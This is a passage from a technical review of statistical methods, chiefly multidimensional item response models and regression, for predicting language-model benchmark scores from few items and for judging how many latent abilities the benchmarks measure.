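3. Let each test language model answer a limited number of items from some of the tasks.
4. Predict its accuracy on 128 reserved items from each task, including tasks from which it has answered nothing.
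5. Average the absolute errors over the tasks.

Only 128 of the tasks were large enough to score in this way. In the main result, the test language models could be given items from 16 of them, leaving 112 with no observed answers. With three abilities and adaptive V-optimal selection, the average error on those 112 tasks was below 7 points after 16 items in total and below 6 after 128.

Part of that error is unavoidable because the reserved items are a sample. If a language model has a true success rate of 75%, its observed score on 128 items will differ from that rate by about 3 points on average. If 75% is typical, an observed error of 7 points corresponds to an error of about 6.3 points in predicting the true success rates.

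The result is impressive for so few answers, but the 112 tasks were new only to the language models under test. α and β were estimated from the answers of the other 55 language models, which had answered every item. A user with an entirely new benchmark would first have to run many language models on it. V-optimality also used the target tasks' item parameters to choose which questions to ask.

#### One ability, regression and task averages

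When the researchers chose all the items in advance, a response model with one ability performed about as well as a version with three until they had 32 items. Using several abilities helped more when items were chosen adaptively. With 16 adaptively chosen items, the two versions were still close overall, but the three-ability version predicted the MATH competition problems much better and the one-ability version predicted SQuAD better. With 128 items, the three-ability version had the lower error on every task and for almost every language model, with Microsoft's phi-4 as a clear exception.

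Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a language model specialised for mathematics, was the hardest to predict. Like Alder and Birch, it has an uneven profile, and fitting several abilities considerably reduced the error in predicting its answers.

The regression baseline used ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large weights. For each target task, it learned from the 55 calibration language models how marks on the observed items relate to average accuracy on the task. With randomly chosen items, regression did best when all the observed items came from a single task or when there were very many. It outperformed V-optimal selection only at 1,024 items.

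Krumdick and colleagues call regression a privileged baseline because it fits a new formula for each target task. That description is fair when the items are chosen at random, but V-optimal selection also gives the response model an advantage, because M contains the items of the target tasks.

The simplest baseline used the average score on each task. For tasks with no observed answers, it used the calibration group's average, so more answers on other tasks never improved the estimate. For tasks with some observed answers, the researchers combined the new language model's average with the group's, counting the group's average as five extra answers. If the group's average is 0.6 and the new language model gets its first two items right, the estimate is (5 × 0.6 + 2)/7, or 0.71.

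#### Prediction within one benchmark

The advantage of modelling several abilities almost disappears when the observed and predicted answers all come from the same task. The table gives each predictor's average error in points, using the best item-selection method available for that predictor.

| Predictor | 2 items | 16 items | 64 items | 128 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several abilities | 8.53 | 5.46 | 3.94 | 3.38 |
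| One ability (2PL) | 8.93 | 5.39 | 3.90 | 3.41 |
| One ability (Rasch) | 11.76 | 6.91 | 4.19 | 3.52 |
| Ridge regression | 10.20 | 6.33 | 4.29 | 3.74 |
| Adjusted task average | 15.17 | 8.52 | 5.01 | 4.11 |

The model with one ability is more accurate in some cases and the model with several is more accurate in others, but they never differ by more than 0.4 points. A single task probably draws on a narrow mix of skills, so most of its α vectors point in similar directions and extra abilities add little. The methods also converge at the right of the table because most of the error there is sampling noise in the 128 reserved marks.

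#### The cost of an item

The number of items can be a poor measure of cost. For GPT-4o, an average question from a task about faulty tables costs 60 times as much as a question about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divide each item's V-optimality score by the average number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the calibration language models processed for it, giving input tokens half weight. This reduced the number of tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000.

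Choosing items by lowest cost alone did much worse. The cost-aware method chose many items from SQuAD and MMLU's miscellaneous questions, but few from some equally cheap tasks that it rated as less informative.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Regression did much better in a large comparison of methods for shortening single benchmarks. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 language models. They calibrated on a random 75% of the language models and repeated each experiment 100 times. These are average errors in points for five of the methods:

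| Method | 50 items | 100 items | 200 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Random sample with ridge regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

With 50 items, regression on a random sample is more accurate than both response-model methods. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning to predict the average matters more than choosing the right items. Trying 10,000 random samples and keeping the best reduced the error only from 2.9 to 2.7. With 200 items, p-IRT and gp-IRT are slightly ahead of regression, so the criticism applies mainly to very short tests.

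Zhang and colleagues also write that a plain random sample beats every other method if it has twice as many items. Their averages don't support this for regression, which has an error of 2.9 with 50 items, compared with 3.3 for the plain average of 100 items. The claim is nearly right for the response model, since with 50 items gp-IRT only equals the plain average of 100 and p-IRT is slightly worse.

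The study seems to contradict the single-task results from WILD, where both 2PL versions beat regression at every budget. Differences in design could explain this. Krumdick and colleagues chose items by their information under the response model, whereas Zhang and colleagues used anchor points. The two studies also used different benchmarks and language models. Krumdick and colleagues scored predictions only on reserved items, but Zhang and colleagues included the observed items in the target score, as most work on shortening benchmarks does. If a language model has answered 100 of the 250 items in a BBH task, 40% of that target score is already known.

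Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, improve on plain regression. They choose items whose marks carry a lot of information about the overall score but little about each other. They then use a form of ridge regression that can raise or lower the predicted score when a language model gets a particular pair of items right. With 30 or 50 calibration language models, this method predicted scores and rankings better than gp-IRT on benchmarks with right-or-wrong marks.

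With only 15 calibration language models, gp-IRT had the lowest error, though its rankings were still relatively poor. Bowyer and colleagues explain that 15 is too few to identify the informative items, so gp-IRT's broadly representative selection is safer. Their comparison doesn't cover calibration sets as large as the 296 language models behind *tinyBenchmarks*, where the item parameters would be more accurate. They found that gp-IRT's own items gave better predictions when regression replaced its prediction step, which suggests that gp-IRT's prediction is weaker than its item selection.

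Someone who needs only one benchmark score from a fixed short test has good reason to use regression, because it is quick, handles continuous scores without a threshold and has no latent axes to fix. But it requires every calibration language model's scores on the chosen items, and a new regression for each different set of items. The item response model can score language models that answered different items, predict results on many tasks from one θ and choose the next item during the test.

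### Comparing language models with each other

An average error of 2 points may be acceptable for a rough score but too large for comparing models. Suppose two models differ by 2 points and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors of that average size. The estimates will put the models in the wrong order about 29% of the time.

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined the short tests from *tinyBenchmarks* and confirmed that gp-IRT estimated average scores fairly well. However, across 70 language models, its ranking differed from the full benchmark's on up to 12% of pairs of models, more often among the stronger ones.

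They also trained ten language models, each with seven billion parameters, that differed only in the random numbers used to initialise them. Differences between their scores are mostly noise for anyone comparing training methods. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores in points. The last column gives a rough upper limit for 100 random items, calculated from the full-benchmark figure by assuming that all the variation is independent from item to item.

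| Benchmark | All items | 100 anchor points | gp-IRT | 100 random items, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.86 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | 0.41 | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 2.06 | 2.42 | 2.1 |

The short tests are much noisier than the full benchmarks, and Madaan and colleagues advise against using them to compare language models. The last column suggests that much of the added noise comes from having only 100 items, and any other test of that length would be similarly noisy. On HellaSwag, the response model does not reduce the noise, and gp-IRT even adds a little.

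Hofmann and colleagues instead select items adaptively. They followed six language models through training, with 61 to 94 saved versions of each, and measured how much the scores moved up and down between versions. They divided the total movement by the net change from start to finish, so a steady rise gives a ratio of about 1. With 100 items per benchmark, the ratio was 30.5 for *tinyBenchmarks* and 6.1 for the adaptive method. The adaptive method was also slightly better at predicting how a language model would rank on another benchmark of the same skill.

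This answers much of the objection for someone monitoring a training run. But it supports a response model with one ability per benchmark, fitted to 102 language models. Hofmann and colleagues also tried multidimensional versions, which gave worse results.

### Language models stronger than the calibration set

People most want a quick estimate for a new language model that may be better than any before it. Zhang and colleagues imitated this by calibrating on the weaker half of their language models and testing on the top 30%:

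| Method | 50 items | 100 items | 200 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of a random sample | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with ridge regression | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| p-IRT | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| gp-IRT | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

With 50 items, regression now has three times the error of a plain average, and adding more items hardly reduces it. The regression penalty pulls predictions towards the calibration scores, which are all lower than the true ones. Bowyer and colleagues found a milder form of this, with predictions too low for the best language models and too high for the worst.

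The response model does much better. With 50 items, gp-IRT is only about 5% worse than the plain average, partly because it includes a weighted average of actual marks. The logistic formula can also extend to abilities above those in the calibration set. But the gap widens with 200 items, and gp-IRT has no advantage for this purpose because it needs a calibration set and does no better than averaging randomly chosen answers.

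One reason for the failure is that weak language models provide little information about hard items. Madaan and colleagues calculated how strongly success on each item correlated with overall accuracy, first among 56 weaker models and then among the 14 strongest. Items that separated the weaker models well often failed to separate the stronger ones, and some items that all the weaker models had failed were informative about the stronger group. When they split the models at random instead, the correlations in the two groups agreed better.

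Suppose every language model used for calibration failed the same 5% of a benchmark's items. If a new language model solves half of those items but the response model predicts that it will fail them all, its benchmark score will be underestimated by 2.5 percentage points.

AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, was the only method in the study that still beat the plain average. It begins with the new language model's marks on a random sample. A regression on the calibration language models' marks then predicts its mark on every item, and the difference between the average predictions for the unobserved and observed items corrects for a sample that happened to be too easy or too hard:

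estimate = observed average + ((J − n)/J) × (average prediction on the unobserved items − average prediction on the observed ones).

If a language model gets 62 of 100 random items right, and the predictions average 0.60 on those items and 0.63 on the other 13,900, the sample was about 3 points harder than the rest. Adding this difference to the observed 0.62 gives an estimate of 0.65. If every prediction is too low by the same amount, the difference stays the same. The same correction could use probabilities from a response model instead of the regression.

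For stronger language models, AIPW reduced the error modestly, by 13% on average with 50 items and by 2% with 200. Bowyer and colleagues also found this kind of correction best for stronger language models, but worse than their own method for models similar to the calibration set.

Maia Polo and colleagues warn that the errors could increase if language models progress rapidly or if one fails easy questions and solves hard ones. They recommend periodically refitting the item parameters and choosing new items. This would help once a few strong language models have answered the whole benchmark, but it can't help with the first strong model.

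WILD provides little evidence on this point. Its test language models were chosen at random, and 17 of the 65 are versions of Qwen, so many of them had closely related models in the calibration set. Krumdick and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, a reasoning model outside the dataset, by observing it on eight tasks and predicting its results on eight others. Letting it reason before answering didn't noticeably worsen the predictions. But one language model on 16 tasks is too little evidence to outweigh the failures that Zhang and colleagues found across 19 benchmarks.

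## How many abilities the data support and what they mean

Every fit needs a value of d, the number of abilities, and people who use the results usually want a name for each ability as well. The marks don't fully determine the number or the names. Different criteria give different values of d for the same response matrix, and rotating the axes changes the abilities to be named without changing any prediction.

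### Criteria for counting abilities

Some criteria start from the correlations between items. Suppose there are two mathematical and two factual items and that, across language models, marks on items of the same kind correlate at 0.6 and marks on items of different kinds at 0.2. The eigenvalues of this table of correlations are 2.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4. They add up to 4, the number of items, so the first component (a weighted sum of the marks) explains 50% of the variance and the second explains 30%. A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order. The analyst keeps the ones before the curve flattens, which are the first two here, although real plots seldom have such a clear bend.

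Horn's parallel analysis, which Krumdick and colleagues used to choose three abilities, replaces the judgement by eye with a comparison against random data. Random eigenvalues are large when items far outnumber language models. For J unrelated items and N language models, the largest is about

(1 + √(J/N))².

A school test with 50 items and 2,000 pupils gives 1.3, while a benchmark with 5,055 items and 134 language models gives 51.

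Under the penalties given earlier, an extra parameter lowers the AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1, and lowers the BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than ½ ln n, where n is the sample size. Held-out log-likelihood has no explicit penalty, but unnecessary abilities lower it because they fit chance patterns in the calibration data, which makes predictions for other language models worse.

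These criteria can disagree without any of them being wrong. Parallel analysis detects any correlation that chance is unlikely to produce. Held-out likelihood measures whether another ability improves predictions with the data available, and a real but weak ability may not. With 5,055 items, each new ability adds about 5,000 discriminations to estimate from the same 134 rows.

### Two, three, four or 22 abilities in the safety data

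Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted one to four abilities directly to the marks of 134 language models on 5,055 safety items. For the held-out figures, they calibrated the items on four fifths of the language models and calculated the marginal likelihood of the other fifth's complete rows.

| Abilities | Held-out log-likelihood | Gain | In-sample log-likelihood | AIC | BIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
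| 1 | −281,521 | | −266,294 | 552,807 | 582,104 |
| 2 | −266,803 | 14,718 | −248,299 | 526,926 | 570,869 |
| 3 | −260,009 | 6,794 | −237,002 | 514,439 | 573,025 |
| 4 | −257,724 | 2,286 | −229,606 | 509,751 | 582,976 |

Each additional ability adds about 5,053 free parameters, so the in-sample log-likelihood has to rise by about 5,053 to lower the AIC and, with n = 134, by about 12,400 to lower the BIC. The second ability raises it by 17,995, which is enough to lower both. The third raises it by 11,297 and the fourth by 7,396, each enough to lower only the AIC, so the BIC is lowest with two abilities.

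The BIC result depends on what counts as one observation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues count each language model as one observation, which is the usual convention for marginal likelihood. If they counted each of the 677,370 marks instead, a new ability would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 33,900 to lower the BIC, and the BIC would be lowest with one ability.

The AIC and the held-out log-likelihood both improve with each added ability up to four, the largest number compared, so neither shows how many abilities are enough. The researchers give the AIC's continued fall as a reason for using held-out data, but the two criteria agree closely. Half the fall in AIC estimates the gain in held-out log-likelihood, and for the second, third and fourth abilities it is 12,941, 6,244 and 2,344, close to the measured gains.

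One reason to stop at two or three abilities is that later ones add little. The geometric mean probability that the item response model assigns to the observed held-out marks is 66.0% with one ability, 67.4% with two, 68.1% with three and 68.4% with four. Some of these gains may also come from similarities between related language models, if the calibration set included relatives of the held-out ones.

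A permutation test gave a count of 22 components. The test shuffles each item's marks among the language models, which preserves the item's share of right answers but removes its correlation with other items. The analyst then counts how many eigenvalues of the real data exceed those of the shuffled data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat 22 as an upper bound, because the method counts too many components when there are far fewer language models than items.

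Near-duplicate items could inflate the count of abilities because they can look like a separate ability. Wide differences in difficulty could also inflate it. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so as ability rises, language models improve first on the easy items and later on the hard ones. Because marks on the two groups rise at different times, a single ability can produce several components.

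For their main results, the researchers fitted a separate 2PL to each of the eight benchmarks, which gave every language model eight abilities, and then ran a factor analysis on the correlations between those abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The comparative fit index, which measures improvement over a model with no correlations, rose from 0.88 with two factors to 0.97 with three, above the conventional threshold of 0.95. One variant of parallel analysis gave three factors and another gave two.

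Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose a three-factor model. Its good fit is less impressive than it looks, because the model has 21 free parameters to reproduce only 28 correlations between eight abilities. The two-stage method also can't find several abilities within a benchmark, since it starts by reducing each benchmark to one. The researchers are confident only that there are at least two abilities, and they accept that their data don't clearly favour two or three.

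### One large factor in capability benchmarks

In WILD, a large collection of capability tasks, a single component explains almost 70% of the variance. Krumdick and colleagues kept three abilities, but the best number for prediction depended on how much the new language model had answered. Two abilities worked well with few tasks and items but poorly with many, where larger numbers of abilities did well. Three was a rather weak choice when all the observed items came from one task. This makes sense, because a few similar answers don't provide enough information to estimate several abilities.

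Some of the standard tests can't be used with very few language models. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) analysed the answers of 29 language models to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of expert-level questions in eight subject domains, to find out whether the domains measure separate abilities. The usual test is confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst specifies the groups of items beforehand and checks how well they fit the data. With only 29 models and 428 questions, the correlation matrix was too degenerate for this test.

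They used four simpler statistics instead, and simulated data with a single ability to find out what values each would take by chance. One statistic was the share of variance in the first three components of the items' marks that the domain labels explained. It was 3.5%, compared with an average of 3.1% in the single-ability simulations and a significance threshold of 4.2%. In simulations with separate domain abilities, this statistic detected them 79% of the time when their correlation was 0.8, but only about a third of the time when it was 0.9. The result therefore makes clearly distinct domain abilities unlikely, but is only weak evidence against highly correlated ones.

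Another of the four statistics is inconsistent with a single ability. Sharma and colleagues correlated the language models' accuracies in each pair of domains and found a median of 0.43. In the single-ability simulations, this median averaged 0.68 and was as low as 0.43 in only 0.6% of them. In the simulations with separate domain abilities, a median of 0.43 was typical when those abilities correlated at 0.5 to 0.6. However, the domain labels did not show separate abilities, and they almost always would have if the abilities were that distinct.

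Therefore, neither a single ability nor the simulated domain abilities can explain both results. Some domains may rely more than others on an ability that does not follow domain boundaries, and statistics based on domain labels could miss it. The study gives good reason to be careful with HLE's subject scores. Its conclusion that one general reasoning factor dominates the benchmark is less secure, particularly because the researchers had to cap the discriminations of 14% to 26% of the items at 5.

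### Model size and the general factor

A large first factor might mostly reflect a language model's size, meaning its number of parameters, rather than its ability. Kearns (2025) argues this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using the accuracies of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BBH. Parallel analysis gave five factors. In an ordinary five-factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and the logarithm of size explained 47% of the variation in that factor.

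Kearns then converted the accuracies to log-odds, with an allowance for guessing, and added model size to the analysis as an influence on every factor. With both changes, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by size.

Another result in the thesis undermines this conclusion. With the log-odds conversion alone, without information about size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%. The conversion therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size barely changed these percentages. Adding size did lower the AIC and BIC, which is good evidence for the weaker claim that size helps to explain the scores.

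Model size also leaves much of the general factor unexplained. After Kearns removed the effect of size from each task, the average rank correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, which is about half of the total of 19. Kearns also reports that a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac found a general factor among 591 language models, and that size explained only a quarter of its variation. Language models of the same size still tend to do well or badly across many tasks, and differences in training are an obvious possible reason.

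The prediction tests support the same conclusion. Kearns left out one task at a time, used the weaker 80% of language models to estimate how scores on that task depended on the factors, and then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The mean squared error was 1.16 for the factors that took size into account and 1.47 for plain principal components. This difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. Predicting from size alone gave an error of 3.56, so a language model's scores on the other tasks contain a lot of information that its size does not.

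### BenchMIRT

*BenchMIRT* (September 2026) tries to find out what benchmarks measure by fitting a multidimensional response model. It was published by Ai2, the research institute behind the Olmo language models, and uses the results of 100 open-weight language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of these are meant to measure reasoning and ten are meant to measure safety.

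Ai2 fitted the model without using any information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two dominant abilities, which it named general reasoning and safety, and found the same two when it repeated the analysis from scratch. The table gives the correlation between each ability and the score on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | General reasoning | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
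| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| BBH | Reasoning | 0.94 | −0.20 |
| GPQA | Reasoning | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| IFEval | Reasoning | 0.72 | −0.34 |
| MATH | Reasoning | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| MuSR | Reasoning | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| JailbreakTrigger | Safety | 0.27 | −0.91 |
| WildJailbreak | Safety | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| Do-Anything-Now | Safety | 0.20 | −0.88 |
| WildGuardTest | Safety | 0.40 | −0.87 |
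| StrongReject | Safety | −0.16 | −0.84 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| ToxiGen | Safety | 0.40 | −0.32 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The minus signs in the last column mean little, because the direction of an axis is arbitrary. With the direction used here, a language model that does well on the safety benchmarks has a low value on this axis.

Scores on most benchmarks follow the ability they are meant to measure, but scores on BBQ and WMDP do not. BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. One of its questions is about a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber, and the model must work out who is who from the evidence given. BBQ scores follow general reasoning closely and are almost unrelated to the safety axis, so a low score may reflect poor reasoning rather than prejudice.

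WMDP tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a language model scores well by refusing or failing to provide it. Models that reason better therefore score worse. Someone who averages WMDP with other safety benchmarks gives weaker models credit for knowing less.

The response model can also help benchmark maintainers find groups of questions that depend on different abilities from the rest. HarmBench's copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, are much less related to safety than its other questions. In WildJailbreak, the 250 harmless prompts out of 2,250 depend more on general reasoning. However, the correlations between abilities and benchmark scores are partly circular, because both are calculated from the same marks. A stricter test would be to predict scores on a safety benchmark that was not used to fit the model.

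In Ai2's test on individual questions, BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out marks, compared with 70% for a method that uses a language model's average score on a benchmark as its chance of answering each question correctly. The simpler method ignores differences in difficulty between questions, so the comparison doesn't show that two abilities are better than one. For example, if a language model has a 0.9 chance of answering each of half the questions correctly and a 0.3 chance on each of the rest, its average is 0.6. The simpler method then predicts a right answer every time and is correct 60% of the time. A response model with one ability can learn which questions are hard, predict wrong answers on those, and be correct 80% of the time.

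The plain average did slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking language models by their performance on randomly held-out questions. This is unsurprising, since the average over some of a benchmark's questions directly estimates the average over the others. BenchMIRT is more useful for choosing questions. With only 10% of the questions, selected for how well they separate strong and weak language models, it gave nearly the same results for reasoning and safety as it did with the full set.

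Ai2 points out that all 100 language models date from March 2025 or earlier, and that different benchmarks could produce different abilities.

### From an axis to a named ability

The names "general reasoning" and "safety" describe one particular pair of axes, but other pairs fit the marks equally well. Alder's and Birch's marks, for example, can be described either as general ability plus a leaning towards one subject or as separate abilities for mathematics and facts. Krumdick and colleagues find a general ability partly because they chose a formula that contains one.

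The choice of benchmarks also affects the axes. In the example with two mathematical and two factual items, the first component gives all four equal weight. If there were six mathematical items instead of two, with the same correlations, the first component would give each mathematical item a weight of 0.39 and each factual item 0.18. An analyst might still call it general ability, but it would be mostly mathematical, although the language models hadn't changed. Similarly, BenchMIRT could find a safety axis because ten of its 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite.

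The number of abilities that the data seem to support also depends on which language models are included. Suppose a model's score on each of two benchmarks is the sum of its general ability, which has a variance of 4 across models, and an independent part specific to that benchmark, which has a variance of 1. The scores then correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. In a collection of models of more similar strength, where general ability has a variance of only 1, they correlate at 0.5. The second collection would seem to have more distinct abilities, even though the benchmarks work in the same way.

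A general factor can appear without a general ability. If each task draws on a random half of a large number of small, unrelated skills, any two tasks share about half of their skills, and their scores correlate at about 0.5. With nineteen such tasks, the first component would explain about 53% of the variance. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used this argument in 1916 against Spearman's theory of general intelligence. For language models, more training data could improve many separate skills at once, which would strengthen the general factor further.

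An axis can also reflect how answers are marked. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call their third factor "contextual harm". It rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, whose abilities correlate at 0.58. These are also the only two of the eight benchmarks marked by string matching, which checks answers for set phrases. A model's tendency to use those phrases could produce the same correlation. The second factor, "truthfulness", rests on TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, though Do-Not-Answer tests whether language models refuse harmful requests. The researchers say that the factor names summarise patterns in the results and may not correspond to validated traits.

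Their first factor, "refusal strictness", has better support. The contrast described earlier between tests of refusal and OR-Bench-Hard also appeared in the fit to individual items, even with only one ability. When the researchers instructed language models to be as cautious as possible, the estimated HarmBench ability rose by a median of 1.69, as expected if that ability measures caution. Because a different instruction can change the estimate this much, the estimate describes a language model together with its instructions.

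Kearns takes two requirements for such names from psychology. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate, and they should correlate more strongly than scores on tests of different abilities do. The second requirement is harder to meet for language models, because a strong general factor makes scores on almost all capability tests correlate.

### Abilities fixed in advance

An analyst can also fix the axes by choosing, before fitting the model, which abilities each item depends on. Each ability then gets its name from the items assigned to it. Taschetto and Fileto did this in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, using ENEM, the Brazilian university entrance exam. They used four abilities, one for each part of the exam: mathematics, natural sciences, human sciences and languages. They estimated the item parameters from the answers of human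 candidates and then scored ten language models.

Like Alder and Birch in the hypothetical example, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 had almost the same overall accuracy (74.9% and 75.4%) but very different ability profiles. DeepSeek R1 had the higher ability in mathematics (1.69 versus −0.42), while GPT-4o was ahead in human sciences (2.04 versus 1.20).

The difference is visible without a multidimensional response model, however, since GPT-4o got 30% of the mathematics items right and DeepSeek R1 got 68%. Taschetto and Fileto also fitted each part of the exam separately with one ability, and no estimate differed from the joint fit by more than 0.12. They attribute these shifts to information that the joint fit takes from the other parts of the exam. But the prior they report for scoring treats the four abilities as independent. With that prior, if each item depends on only one ability, answers about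 history can't affect the estimate for mathematics, and the shifts must come from differences in the item parameters. They leave a formal comparison of the two fits to future work.

Using human answers solves the shortage of test-takers, but it assumes that an item separates strong and weak language models in the same way as it separates people. One result casts doubt on this assumption. Llama 4 Scout got 27% of the mathematics items right and Llama 4 Maverick got 32%, yet Scout's estimated ability was much higher (0.80 versus −0.62). Both accuracies are close to guessing, so luck on a few heavily weighted items could explain the reversal.

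Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, use a much finer, predefined structure of 35 mathematical abilities, ranging from algebra to multi-step problem solving. A language model filled in a table of which abilities each question needs, and experts checked a random 10% of the entries. The researchers then estimated the abilities of 41 language models with a neural version of the multidimensional response model, in which an increase in any ability never lowers the chance of a correct answer.

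Predictions for unseen questions from the same benchmark had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.89. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would give 0.5. Estimates were unreliable for abilities with fewer than ten questions. Nineteen abilities had enough questions in all three mathematics benchmarks. For 14 of these, the estimates from every pair of benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.5.

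That agreement meets the first of the two requirements but not the second. A language model that is generally good at mathematics will do well on algebra in one benchmark and geometry in another, so a single mathematical ability could produce similar correlations. To show that algebra and geometry are separate abilities, the algebra estimates from one benchmark would have to agree more closely with a second benchmark's algebra estimates than with that second benchmark's geometry estimates.
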